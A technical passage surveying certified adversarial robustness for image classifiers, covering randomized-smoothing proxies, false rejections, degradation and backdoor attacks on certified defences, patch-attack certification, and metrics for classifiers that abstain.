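Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a marginal guarantee to make certification cheaper. Their method, ProxC, replaces the smoothing certifier with a proxy that adds noise to the input once, runs the model and approves the prediction if the score exceeds a threshold λ. For any choice of x′ within a radius r of x, the guarantee is

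P(F(x′) ≠ F(x) and the proxy approves x′) ≤ η.

The probability is over the clean input, the calibration set and the noise. F is the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies.

To set λ, they run the full smoothing certifier on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images without a certificate can lead to a false approval, so they choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of these images. They allow for attacks by lowering the target rate from η to Φ(Φ⁻¹(η) − r/σ). With η = 5% and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.4% at radius 0.5.

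The table gives their ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 and η = 5%. Smoothing used 2,000 samples per image.

| Radius | Certified by smoothing | Certified and correct | Approved by proxy | Approved and correct | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 60.00% | 72.88% | 56.78% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 46.29% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
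| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 29.01% | 28.04% | 0.26% |

The proxy's decision takes one run of the model instead of 1,950, but the prediction still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. A system can also use the proxy first and run the full certifier only on the images the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this approves 72.35% of images and needs an average of 829 runs per image. The share approved is higher than with smoothing alone because it includes images the proxy approves without a valid certificate.

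There is no result for a radius of 0.75, probably because the calibration sets are too small. The target at that radius is 0.08%, but the calibration formula adds one false approval to the observed count as a precaution, so with 500 images the calculated rate can't go below 1/501, or 0.2%. About 1,200 images would make the target attainable. A variant that averages over thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image does produce results at a radius of 0.75. With a vision transformer, it approves up to 38.9% of images at that radius, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

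The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, not as a share of approvals. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approves only 29% of images, so the guarantee allows up to 17% of its approvals to be false. The measured share was about 1%. The limit also applies to the average over calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can exceed it. With the vision transformer at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

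Zargarbashi and colleagues list the best deterministic networks at 41.2% for a radius of 0.14, below the proxy's 48.53%. They warn against comparing the two directly because the deterministic networks have a proof for each certified image. They recommend the proxy for uses that tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs to send to the full certifier.

An adversary can get around the guarantee in two ways. One is to submit only images from a rare class or unusual group, for which the false-approval rate can exceed 5%. The other is to submit the same image repeatedly, because the guarantee covers one draw of noise per input and the proxy draws fresh noise for every query. If the proxy wrongly approves a particular altered image 4% of the time, an adversary who submits it 50 times has an 87% chance of at least one approval. A deployed system would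 therefore have to limit repeated submissions, including near-copies of the same image.

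## Counting the robust inputs a defence rejects

A system that answers only when it finds a certificate will sometimes turn away inputs it should have accepted. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write such a system as

F⊥(x) = F(x) if the certifier proves F locally robust at x for ε, and ⊥ otherwise.

Here ⊥ means that the system abstains because it has no certificate. A false rejection occurs when the system abstains on an input that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted perturbation has caused the model to misclassify.

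### Conflicting names for the same error

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because authors disagree about what counts as a positive. Mangal and colleagues treat a certificate as the positive result, so they call a sound certifier free of false positives. Lorenz and colleagues follow the same convention when they call a robust input without a certificate a false negative. In attack detection, the positive result is an alarm, so the same input would be a false positive. Other authors treat a verifier as a search for counterexamples and use "false positive" for a reported violation that isn't genuine.

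| Received input | Response | Certifier's term | Detector's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correctly classified, locally robust | Reject | False negative | False positive |
| Unaltered, correctly classified, not locally robust | Reject | True negative | False positive |
| Altered so that the class is wrong | Accept, although not locally robust | False positive | False negative |

In the second row, the user loses a correct answer even though the certifier makes no mistake, so a perfect certifier can still have a high false rejection rate.

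### Rejection rates with and without an attack

On unaltered inputs, the false rejection rate is the share of correct predictions that get no certificate:

clean rate = (accuracy − VRA) / accuracy.

In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the model classified 900 correctly and the verifier certified 600 of those. The clean rate, which is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects, is therefore 300/900, or 33.3%. The verifier also certified 40 of the 100 wrong predictions, so the system rejects 360 inputs. Someone reviewing those 360 would find that 83% are false rejections.

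Under attack, a correctly classified input counts as falsely rejectable if the adversary can find any x′ within ε of it that the model still classifies correctly but the verifier does not certify. Leaving the input unaltered is also permitted, so this rate is never below the clean one. With a sound verifier, it equals

attack rate = (accuracy − G) / accuracy,

where G is the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly at every x′ within ε. An evaluator who knows G can calculate the attack rate, and G is usually the more useful figure because it tells users how many correct answers they can still count on.

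G and VRA at ε are different quantities. Mangal and colleagues prove that VRA is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if permitted changes never alter the true class, but their theorem concerns a model that always answers. For a system that abstains when it has no certificate, VRA is the share of unaltered inputs it answers correctly, and an adversary may be able to lower that share.

### Loose verifiers and the check itself

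On unaltered inputs, a false rejection can come from a weak verifier or from a real counterexample within ε. Published attack results help separate the two. The table uses the figures given earlier for GloRo and the CTBench networks of Mao and colleagues, in percentage points of the whole test set.

| Network | Limit | Correct but rejected | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
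| GloRo | ℓ2, 36/255 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| IBP | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 11.50 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 14.41 | 11.13 | 3.28 |
| MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.87 | 18.26 | 0.61 |

A better verifier could help only with the undecided inputs, because even an exact verifier would reject the rest. Undecided inputs account for up to 10.8 of the 18.6 points for GloRo, but at most 0.61 of the 18.87 points for MTL-IBP at 8/255.

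The CTBench networks have so few undecided inputs partly because Mao and colleagues used a slow, complete verifier. A deployed system has less time. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing, constraint solvers and linear relaxations too computationally demanding to run on every input, and recommend Lipschitz checks instead. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) builds on GloRo and gives a formal proof about the certifier's code, which rules out false certificates caused by rounding in the certification function. To reduce false rejections, a system could run the fast check first and send only the failures to an exact verifier, if the application can tolerate the delay.

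The second cause remains even with unlimited time, and an adversary can exploit it. For example, a classifier might take a single number and return "positive" above 0 and "negative" below, with ε = 1. A true input of 1.5 passes the check, because every number from 0.5 to 2.5 is positive. The adversary moves it to 0.8. The classifier still correctly returns "positive", but the region around 0.8 crosses the boundary, running from −0.2 to 1.8, so the system abstains.

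The system receives only 0.8, which it rejects because the value could equally be an original input of −0.2 that an adversary has moved by 1. If no real input falls near −0.2, the rejection is unnecessary, but the check has no information about which inputs are real. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for every defence based on local robustness, whether its verifier is complete or incomplete. An input that such a defence flags may have the same class as every valid input within ε. The paper's experiments show that an adversary can exploit this to make state-of-the-art certified defences reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly.

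### Why guaranteed acceptance needs a margin of 2ε

In the one-dimensional example, an exact check always accepts a true input above 2, however the adversary moves it. It accepts unaltered inputs between 1 and 2, but the adversary can move them so that the check rejects them. It rejects inputs between 0 and 1 even without an attack. The same holds in any number of dimensions.

Suppose the model is locally robust at x for a radius of 2ε, and the adversary moves x to x′, at most ε away. The check at x′ examines every point z within ε of x′. By the triangle inequality,

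‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε,

so z has the same class as x, and an exact check accepts x′.

A margin smaller than 2ε is not enough. If the model gives a different class to some point z within 2ε of x, the adversary can choose x′ halfway between x and z. The check at x′ must then fail, because x and z are both within ε of x′ and have different classes. With an exact verifier, G is therefore the model's robust accuracy at 2ε. For stored images there is a small difference, because the halfway point may fall between two permitted pixel values.

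Guaranteed acceptance requires classes to be further apart than ordinary robustness does. Mangal and colleagues assume that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, which leaves room for a boundary about ε from each. To guarantee acceptance, the boundary must be 2ε from each, so the classes have to be more than 4ε apart.

An incomplete verifier that proves robustness within 2ε of x might still fail to prove it within ε of x′, even though the first result implies the second. Interval bounds under ℓ∞ avoid this problem because the region around x′ lies inside the larger region around x, so its intervals can't be wider. A global Lipschitz check also avoids it, since a margin at x large enough for 2ε leaves a margin at x′ large enough for ε. Verifiers that choose a different approximation for each region, or that run out of time, may fail at x′, so for them VRA at 2ε does not by itself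 guarantee G.

### Reading the guarantee from a smoothing curve

Randomised smoothing has the required property, apart from sampling error. The half-space formula given earlier implies that moving an image by a distance t lowers σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by at most t. An image with a certified radius of 2ε therefore still has a certified radius of at least ε after any permitted change. Certified accuracy at 2ε is thus a lower bound on G, and an evaluator can read it from a published curve.

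The table does this for the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019.

| σ | Run-time ε | Correct and accepted, unaltered images | Guaranteed correct and accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 46% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 38% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 33% | 19% |

For a run-time check at 0.5, the classifier with σ = 0.25 scores highest on unaltered images, but the curve gives no guarantee for it under attack. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius it can certify is 0.95, just below the required 1.0. Even with more samples, an image would need a p_A of about 0.99997 to reach that radius. The classifier with σ = 0.50 scores 3 points lower on unaltered images but guarantees 37% under attack. If its certified accuracy at radius 0 is taken as its accuracy, its false rejection rate is about 19% on unaltered images and at most 35%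 under attack.

Large certified radii therefore matter more in a run-time defence than in an ordinary comparison at ε. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a check at 0.5, Gaussian training falls from 45.7% to a guaranteed 23.7%. CAT-RS, one of the specialised methods that do worse on hard images, falls only from 50.5% to 38.5%.

Sampling error adds a little to the required radius. With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a perturbation of size ε can move an image whose true radius is exactly 1.0 to a point where the true radius is 0.5, and CERTIFY will almost never certify the full 0.5 there. To make acceptance 99.9% likely, the original radius has to be about 1.015 with 100,000 votes, or about 1.16 with 1,000. A deployed system will probably use fewer votes than the offline evaluation, so the evaluator should calculate this allowance for the deployed number.

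An attack gives an upper bound on G. The evaluator searches within ε of each accepted image for an x′ that fails the check. For a GloRo network, this is an ordinary attack with ⊥ as the target class. The bound is the share of images that stay correct and accepted. G may be lower, because a stronger attack might have forced more rejections.

### Round-trip certified accuracy for patch attacks

Researchers working on patch attacks measure the same thing under another name. In this threat model, the adversary can change every pixel inside one square of a fixed size but none outside it. A patch 16 pixels wide covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. In the physical world, the patch could be a sticker.

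Yatsura and co-authors proposed round-trip certified accuracy in 2023. An image is round-trip certified if the defence certifies both the original and every patched version of it, and round-trip certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both round-trip certified and correctly classified. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a new defence. Certifying a patched image means allowing for a second patch elsewhere, so round-trip certification has to allow for two patches on the original image, just as two perturbations of size ε can add up to 2ε.

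MRCert and an earlier defence, PatchCURE, both cover parts of the image with masks, chosen so that every possible patch is completely hidden by at least one of them. PatchCURE certifies an image if the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks. If a patch has changed the model's prediction, PatchCURE may still recover the correct class, but it can never certify the patched image, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original class and the predictions disagree.

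MRCert first estimates whether the image already contains a patch. It certifies an apparently unpatched image if the prediction is the same under every combination of three masks. For an image that appears to contain one patch, it looks for a mask that hides the patch, then checks that three further masks don't change the resulting prediction. An original image is round-trip certified if the prediction is the same under every combination of four masks, which is equivalent to PatchCURE's test for two patches.

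The next table gives the ImageNet results. VOT is a smoothing-based defence.

| Patch width | Defence | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
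| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

A reader who compared only certified accuracy would choose PatchCURE, which scores highest at both sizes but is the only one of these defences that cannot certify a successfully attacked image. MRCert keeps its guarantee for about two thirds of its certified images at 16 pixels and two fifths at 32. At 48 pixels it would keep the guarantee for none, since Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of that size.

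They also attacked 500 images from each data set. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, the attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 14.6%. MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 44.2% of the attacked images, compared with 12.8% for PatchCURE, which certified only images on which the attack had failed. MRCert's 44.2% is higher than the 38.7% calculated from clean images, as expected, because the 38.7% is a lower bound. Certifying the entire ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which would suit an offline audit better than real-time use, such as in a moving car's camera.

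### Backdoors that force rejection

A degradation attack with changes of at most ε can only affect inputs whose robust radius is below 2ε. An adversary with access to training can affect inputs beyond this limit. In the backdoor attack of Lorenz and colleagues, the trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the corner of the image. The adversary adds a few triggered images with random labels to the training data. The network can't learn a stable class for such images, so its scores for them are close together and certification fails.

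On MNIST, poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the share of triggered images certified as robust from 88.3% to 3.5% for a conventionally trained network at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. Poisoning 0.5% lowered it to 8.9%. The paper's abstract attributes the 95-percentage-point drop mentioned earlier to 1% poisoning, but the detailed results report it for an adversary who controls the whole training process. With poisoned data alone, the largest drop was about 85 points.

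The 95-point case is also the clearest example of false rejection. Lorenz and colleagues trained those networks to keep classifying triggered images correctly, and accuracy on these images averaged 98.6%. At a limit of 0.05, the certifier approved none of the images, so the system would have withheld every answer even though nearly all were correct. In the poisoning attack, by contrast, the accuracy of conventionally trained networks on triggered images also fell, to 29.3% on average, so many of those rejections would have been justified.

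An accuracy test would miss the first kind of backdoor even if the test set included the trigger. Existing defences did little better. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer of a poisoned network and retraining it raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. Two methods for detecting backdoors found nothing, probably because they look for a trigger that pushes images towards one class.

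### What the fallback costs

Whether a false rejection matters depends on what happens next. A login system might refuse access, a car might stop or hand control to its driver, and an app store might send a program to a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues describe the cost with two formulas. If a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, then

average utility = (1 − a) × model's utility + a × fallback's utility,

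average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost.

The second formula includes the model's running time for every input because the system always runs the model first. Suppose the model takes 10 milliseconds per input and a person takes 10 seconds. The average is then 2.01 seconds per input at an abstention rate of 20%, and 3.61 seconds at 36%. With 10,000 inputs a day, the 20% rate produces 2,000 reviews, which one person can finish in an eight-hour shift. The 36% rate produces 3,600, which is 720 more than one person can finish in that shift.

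Certified inputs tend to be easier than rejected ones, so the utility formula has to use the model's accuracy on the inputs it accepts. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the model is right on 90% of all inputs but on 600 of the 640 it accepts, or 93.75%. If a fallback gets 80% of the 360 rejected inputs right, the system gives 600 + 288 = 888 correct answers. Using the model's overall accuracy of 90% would give 864. The fallback's accuracy also has to be measured on rejected inputs, where it will probably be lower than its average.

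The model alone would have given 900 correct answers on these unaltered inputs, so adding the check loses 12 of them. The check is worth having only if attacks are likely enough, or wrong answers harmful enough, to justify that loss.

Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, and say that a worst-case limit on forced abstentions would help. Certified accuracy at 2ε provides such a limit for changes within ε. The ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50 guarantees a correct, accepted answer on 37% of images at ε = 0.5, so an adversary who attacks every image can force abstention on at most 63%, again ignoring sampling error. The limit doesn't cover a backdoor trigger, which changes the image by more than ε.

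*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the usual way of certifying a cascade, which uses a second certified model as a fallback, is unsound. A permitted change to the input can switch the system from one model to the other, and neither model's certificate covers the switch. Picking the smoothed classifier with the largest radius for each image has the same flaw.

A two-model cascade can be repaired simply by accepting the second model's certified class only if the first model predicts the same class at that input. If the first model certifies a class at some x′ within ε of x, that class must match its prediction at x, so the cascade can't return different classes at x and x′. It can still abstain, and if the models often disagree, many inputs will go to the next fallback.

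### Certified but wrong

A run-time defence can also accept a wrong answer when the certifier works correctly, for example if the model misclassifies the original input. Zhou and colleagues point out that an adversary can look for such inputs and obtain certificates for them, so lower accuracy on clean images also weakens security.

The other way to get a certificate for the wrong class is to change the input by more than ε. In the one-dimensional example, an adversary who moves 1.5 to −1.5 gets a certificate for "negative", because every number from −2.5 to −0.5 is negative. Such certificates are sometimes called spoofed, although the proof is correct for the input the system received. A large certified radius does not protect against this, since the adversary may have moved the input deep into the wrong class.

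The adversary must go further than the nearest boundary. If the model is locally robust at x for radius r and the system certifies a different class at x′ for ε, the distance between x and x′ must exceed r + ε. Otherwise the two regions would share a point that the model would have to assign to two classes. Raising ε therefore makes spoofing harder, but it also increases false rejections.

An adversary may easily cover the extra distance with photographs. Adding 0.05 to each value of a 224 by 224 colour image makes it slightly brighter and changes it by an ℓ2 length of 19.4, while the certified radii are around 1. Not every brightness change fools a classifier, but an adversary can use smooth changes in light or colour to search far beyond the certified region without making the image look suspicious.

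Lorenz and colleagues used a backdoor attack to poison networks trained for certification. The attack did not reduce the certified share at the largest limit, 0.05, where the certifier still approved 93.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on triggered images averaged only 8.8% over the five networks trained at different limits, so most of the approved predictions must have been wrong. Monitoring the abstention rate would have revealed almost no sign of the attack.

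Certificates can help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that use the information in a certificate, and report that these found smaller adversarial changes more than twice as often as any earlier method and reduced the median size by up to 34%. The certified radius rules out shorter changes, so an attacker who knows it can start the search further out. The resulting examples all lie outside the certified region, so the guarantee still holds. A deployed system can avoid publishing the radius, but this won't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model.

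Cullen and colleagues (2024) accept that adversarial examples outside the certified region won't surprise specialists. They worry that other users will hear "robust to adversarial examples" and feel safer than they are. In 2025 the same group described a related problem as "detection without distinction". A certificate rules out adversarial examples near the received input, but it doesn't show whether an adversary has already altered that input.

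Mangal and colleagues had argued the opposite side two years earlier. They use the argument given above for run-time certificates to prove that an input accepted by F⊥ is not an adversarial example, whether or not anyone altered it. This answers the objection within the threat model, but the proof assumes that the adversary stays within ε, and the defender cannot confirm this from the received image.

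They also defend the small-norm threat model itself, because nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" and they regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. That is a good reason to measure VRA and to prefer models that score well on it. It is less reassuring to someone running a system whose adversary can repaint a road sign. Cullen and colleagues are right on that point, and it would be false to describe an accepted input as "verified authentic".

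An evaluator can roughly estimate the exposure by applying realistic changes larger than ε, such as shifts in lighting, rotations or stickers, and counting the wrong answers that the system accepts. The test should include an attack that searches directly for certified errors, because random changes of the same kind will miss most of them.

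## Scoring classifiers that may abstain under attack

The run-time systems in the previous section abstain when a certifier finds no proof. A designer can instead train the network to abstain, or attach a detector that flags suspicious inputs. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained a classifier together with the region of inputs on which it abstains, because in many safety-critical uses a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Anyone who scores such a system must decide whether abstaining on a perturbed input counts as a success.

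### Three ways to charge for a rejection

As before, f(x) = ⊥ means that the system abstains, and y is the true class. Standard robust error treats an abstention like a wrong answer:

standard robust error = share of inputs with f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x.

Robust error with detection, the measure used by Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, forgives abstentions on altered inputs but not on the original:

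robust error with detection = share of inputs with f(x) ≠ y, or with f(x′) neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ within ε of x.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this makes it free to reject even the tiniest change. Their total robust loss charges for a rejection according to the size of the change:

total robust loss = average over inputs of max c(x′), with the maximum taken over all x′ within ε of x.

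The penalty c(x′) is 1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right class, and ℓ(r) for an abstention, where r is the distance from the original input x to the perturbed input x′. Chen and colleagues use two forms of ℓ. The step loss is 1 for r up to sε, where s is a chosen fraction, and 0 for larger r. The ramp loss, (1 − r/ε)^t, falls gradually from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε.

The table scores ten invented inputs under all three measures, with t = 1 for the ramp.

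| Behaviour of the classifier | Inputs | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection | Total robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for every permitted change | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never wrong, but abstains on some changes, the smallest of size 0.8ε | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Never wrong, but abstains on some changes, the smallest of size 0.1ε | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Correct on the original, wrong class for some change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
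| Abstains on the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong on the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) | 5.2 (52%) |

All three measures give an error of 100% to a classifier that abstains on every input, because they count abstaining on the original input as an error. An evaluator who looked only at perturbed inputs would give the same classifier a perfect score, since it never returns a wrong class.

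Even if clean rejections are penalized, a classifier could answer correctly on the stored test images and abstain on anything that differs from them by even one step of 1/255, the smallest change a stored image can contain. Its robust error with detection would be zero. At ε = 8/255, one step is an eighth of ε, so the ramp loss with t = 1 gives this classifier a total robust loss of 87.5%. The step loss penalizes it only if s is at least 0.125. Chen and colleagues used values of s up to 0.1, which at this ε corresponds to less than one step.

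The right charge depends on the application, so they recommend plotting the total robust loss under the step loss for every s from 0 to 1. The curve starts at the robust error with detection and ends at the standard robust error. A user can compute the loss for other charges from this curve, and for the ramp with t = 1 the loss is the area under it. In the example, the curve is at 30% up to s = 0.1, 50% from there to 0.8, and 70% beyond, so the area is 52%.

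### How the charge changes the ranking

A real defence can come close to the trick with stored images. CCAT, a method from 2020, trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and abstains when confidence is low. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. But for 99.30% of the images, Chen and colleagues found a change no larger than 0.02 that made CCAT abstain.

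The paper's own method, CPR, runs a short PGD attack on each input and abstains if the attack changes the predicted class. The next table gives the total robust loss on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Method | Step, s = 0 | Step, s = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| TRADES, abstains at low confidence | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
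| PGD training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 |

CPR has the lowest loss under both step penalties for rejection, but a higher loss than TRADES under the ramp penalty, because it tends to reject inputs with large changes and the ramp still penalizes those rejections. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best CPR network had a robust error with detection of 42.9%, compared with 50.0% for the best of the other methods. These figures come from attacks on 1,000 images, so a stronger attack could raise them. CPR also gives no certificate, since its check is only a PGD search.

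### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly are equivalent tasks if computing time is unlimited and the detector's ε is twice the classifier's, even though detection looks easier. The following procedure turns a detector into a classifier that never abstains, and the classifier's standard robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at ε. The classifier receives an input x̂ that an adversary has moved by at most ε/2 from the original x.

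1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, output that class.
2. If it abstains, search every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class it gives there.
3. If no such point exists, output a random class.

This works when the detector is robust on the original x, meaning that it classifies x correctly and, within ε of x, either returns the right class or abstains. The search in step 2 must find an accepted point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another accepted point first, that point is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its class is also right.

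A one-dimensional example shows why the radius halves. Let x = 0 and ε = 1. The detector returns "cat" between −0.05 and 0.05, abstains from there out to a distance of 1, and returns "dog" beyond that. If the adversary moves x to 0.5, the search covers 0 to 1 and finds only "cat", but at 0.6 it covers 0.1 to 1.1 and finds only "dog". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

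Conversely, a classifier can be turned into a detector that abstains whenever the classifier assigns a different class to some point within ε/2 of the received input. The detector's robust error with detection at ε is no higher than the classifier's robust error at ε/2. However, the detector may answer correctly only on those unaltered inputs where the classifier was robust. A run-time certifier with radius ε/2 does this in practice, though it also rejects robust inputs when it fails to prove their robustness.

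### A plausibility check for published detectors

Nobody can run the search in step 2 on a large network in reasonable time, so the reduction doesn't produce a usable classifier. It is still useful for checking published claims. It uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no further training data. If a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, that result implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, however slow. When Tramèr wrote, the highest known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%.

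Many papers report only how often the detector flags clean inputs (the false-positive rate) and how often it misses attacked ones (the false-negative rate). If both rates apply to the same detection threshold, then

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + error on clean inputs.

For example, Raghuram and co-authors' 2021 detector had error rates of at most 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 4.0, with a clean error of 5%. The claimed robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 56%. The evaluator compares this with 10%, the best robust accuracy of any ordinary classifier at a limit of 2.0. A single summary score, such as the area under the detector's ROC curve, isn't enough for this calculation.

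Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, six of which appear below.

| Detector | Data set and norm | ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best known robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and co-authors, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and co-authors, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and co-authors, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
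| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and co-authors, 2019 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and co-authors, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The results of twelve of the 14 detector papers implied a classifier more robust than any known one. Nine exceeded the best known figure by 11 points or more, and the other three by 2, 4 and 7 points, though Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the papers used a fixed set of attacks that did not account for the detector. Later researchers broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

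The best CPR network passes the check because its robust accuracy with detection, 57.1% at 8/255, is below the 79% that ordinary classifiers reach at 4/255. Passing is weak evidence, because a false claim can also be low enough to pass. The comparison should use the best robust classifier known at the time of the evaluation, not the 2022 figures.

### What the reduction does not show

The claim is implausible but has not been disproved. The implied classifier may spend unlimited time on each input, which might make it much more robust than current classifiers. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but still do much worse on new ones. He presents this as an argument from experience.

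The argument is weaker for certified defences, where unlimited time clearly helps because a program could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted image. The published figures were nevertheless consistent with the reduction. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At limits of 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

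Detection is still useful despite this result. A user who can tolerate abstentions gets protection against changes twice as large, and a detector may be fast when the equivalent classifier is slow. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the reduction doesn't cover patch detectors.

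Abstaining has a price on unaltered data as well. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved for a two-class problem that an abstain option can improve robustness only at the expense of performance on unperturbed inputs, whatever rule decides when to abstain. Tramèr's reduction leads to a similar conclusion, because a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness for classifiers at ε carries over to detectors at 2ε. (His paper prints ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

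### Certified networks with a trained reject output

Stronger attacks have broken most detectors, so Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built one whose performance a verifier can prove. Their network has an extra abstain class with its own trained weights, whereas the ⊥ output of a GloRo Net comes from a Lipschitz bound. The verifier must show that at every point in the permitted region, each wrong class scores below either the true class or the abstain class. If it succeeds, an adversary limited to that region can make the network abstain but can't make it give a wrong answer.

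Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use several abstain classes because a single one may not capture every kind of adversarial image. They keep these classes separate rather than merging them into one with an extra layer, because interval bounds get looser with each layer. Training otherwise tends to make several abstain classes respond to the same images, so the researchers add a penalty for abstain classes that contribute too little.

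The table gives their CIFAR-10 comparison for ℓ∞ limits. Verified error is the share of images for which the verifier found no proof.

| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | IBP, no abstain class | 49.49% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.40% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | 43.28% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | IBP, no abstain class | 31.03% | 78.12% |
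| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.63% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | 33.75% | 62.81% |

Part of the improvement in the rows for several abstain classes comes from verifying with β-CROWN, which is tighter than interval bounds. With interval bounds, the same networks have verified errors of 61.45% and 64.57%. At 8/255, switching verifiers accounts for 3.90 of the 6.08 points gained over a single abstain class.

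A more serious problem in the last row is that the network fails on 66.25% of unaltered images, yet its verified error under attack is only 62.81%. Robust error with detection can never be lower than the clean error, because it includes every failure on an original image. The verification condition, however, accepts an abstention anywhere in the region, including at the original. The network must therefore abstain on at least 3.44% of the test images without any attack, and the verified error counts these abstentions as successes. By Tramèr's definition, the network's robust accuracy with detection is at most 33.75%, not the 37.19% implied by the verified error.

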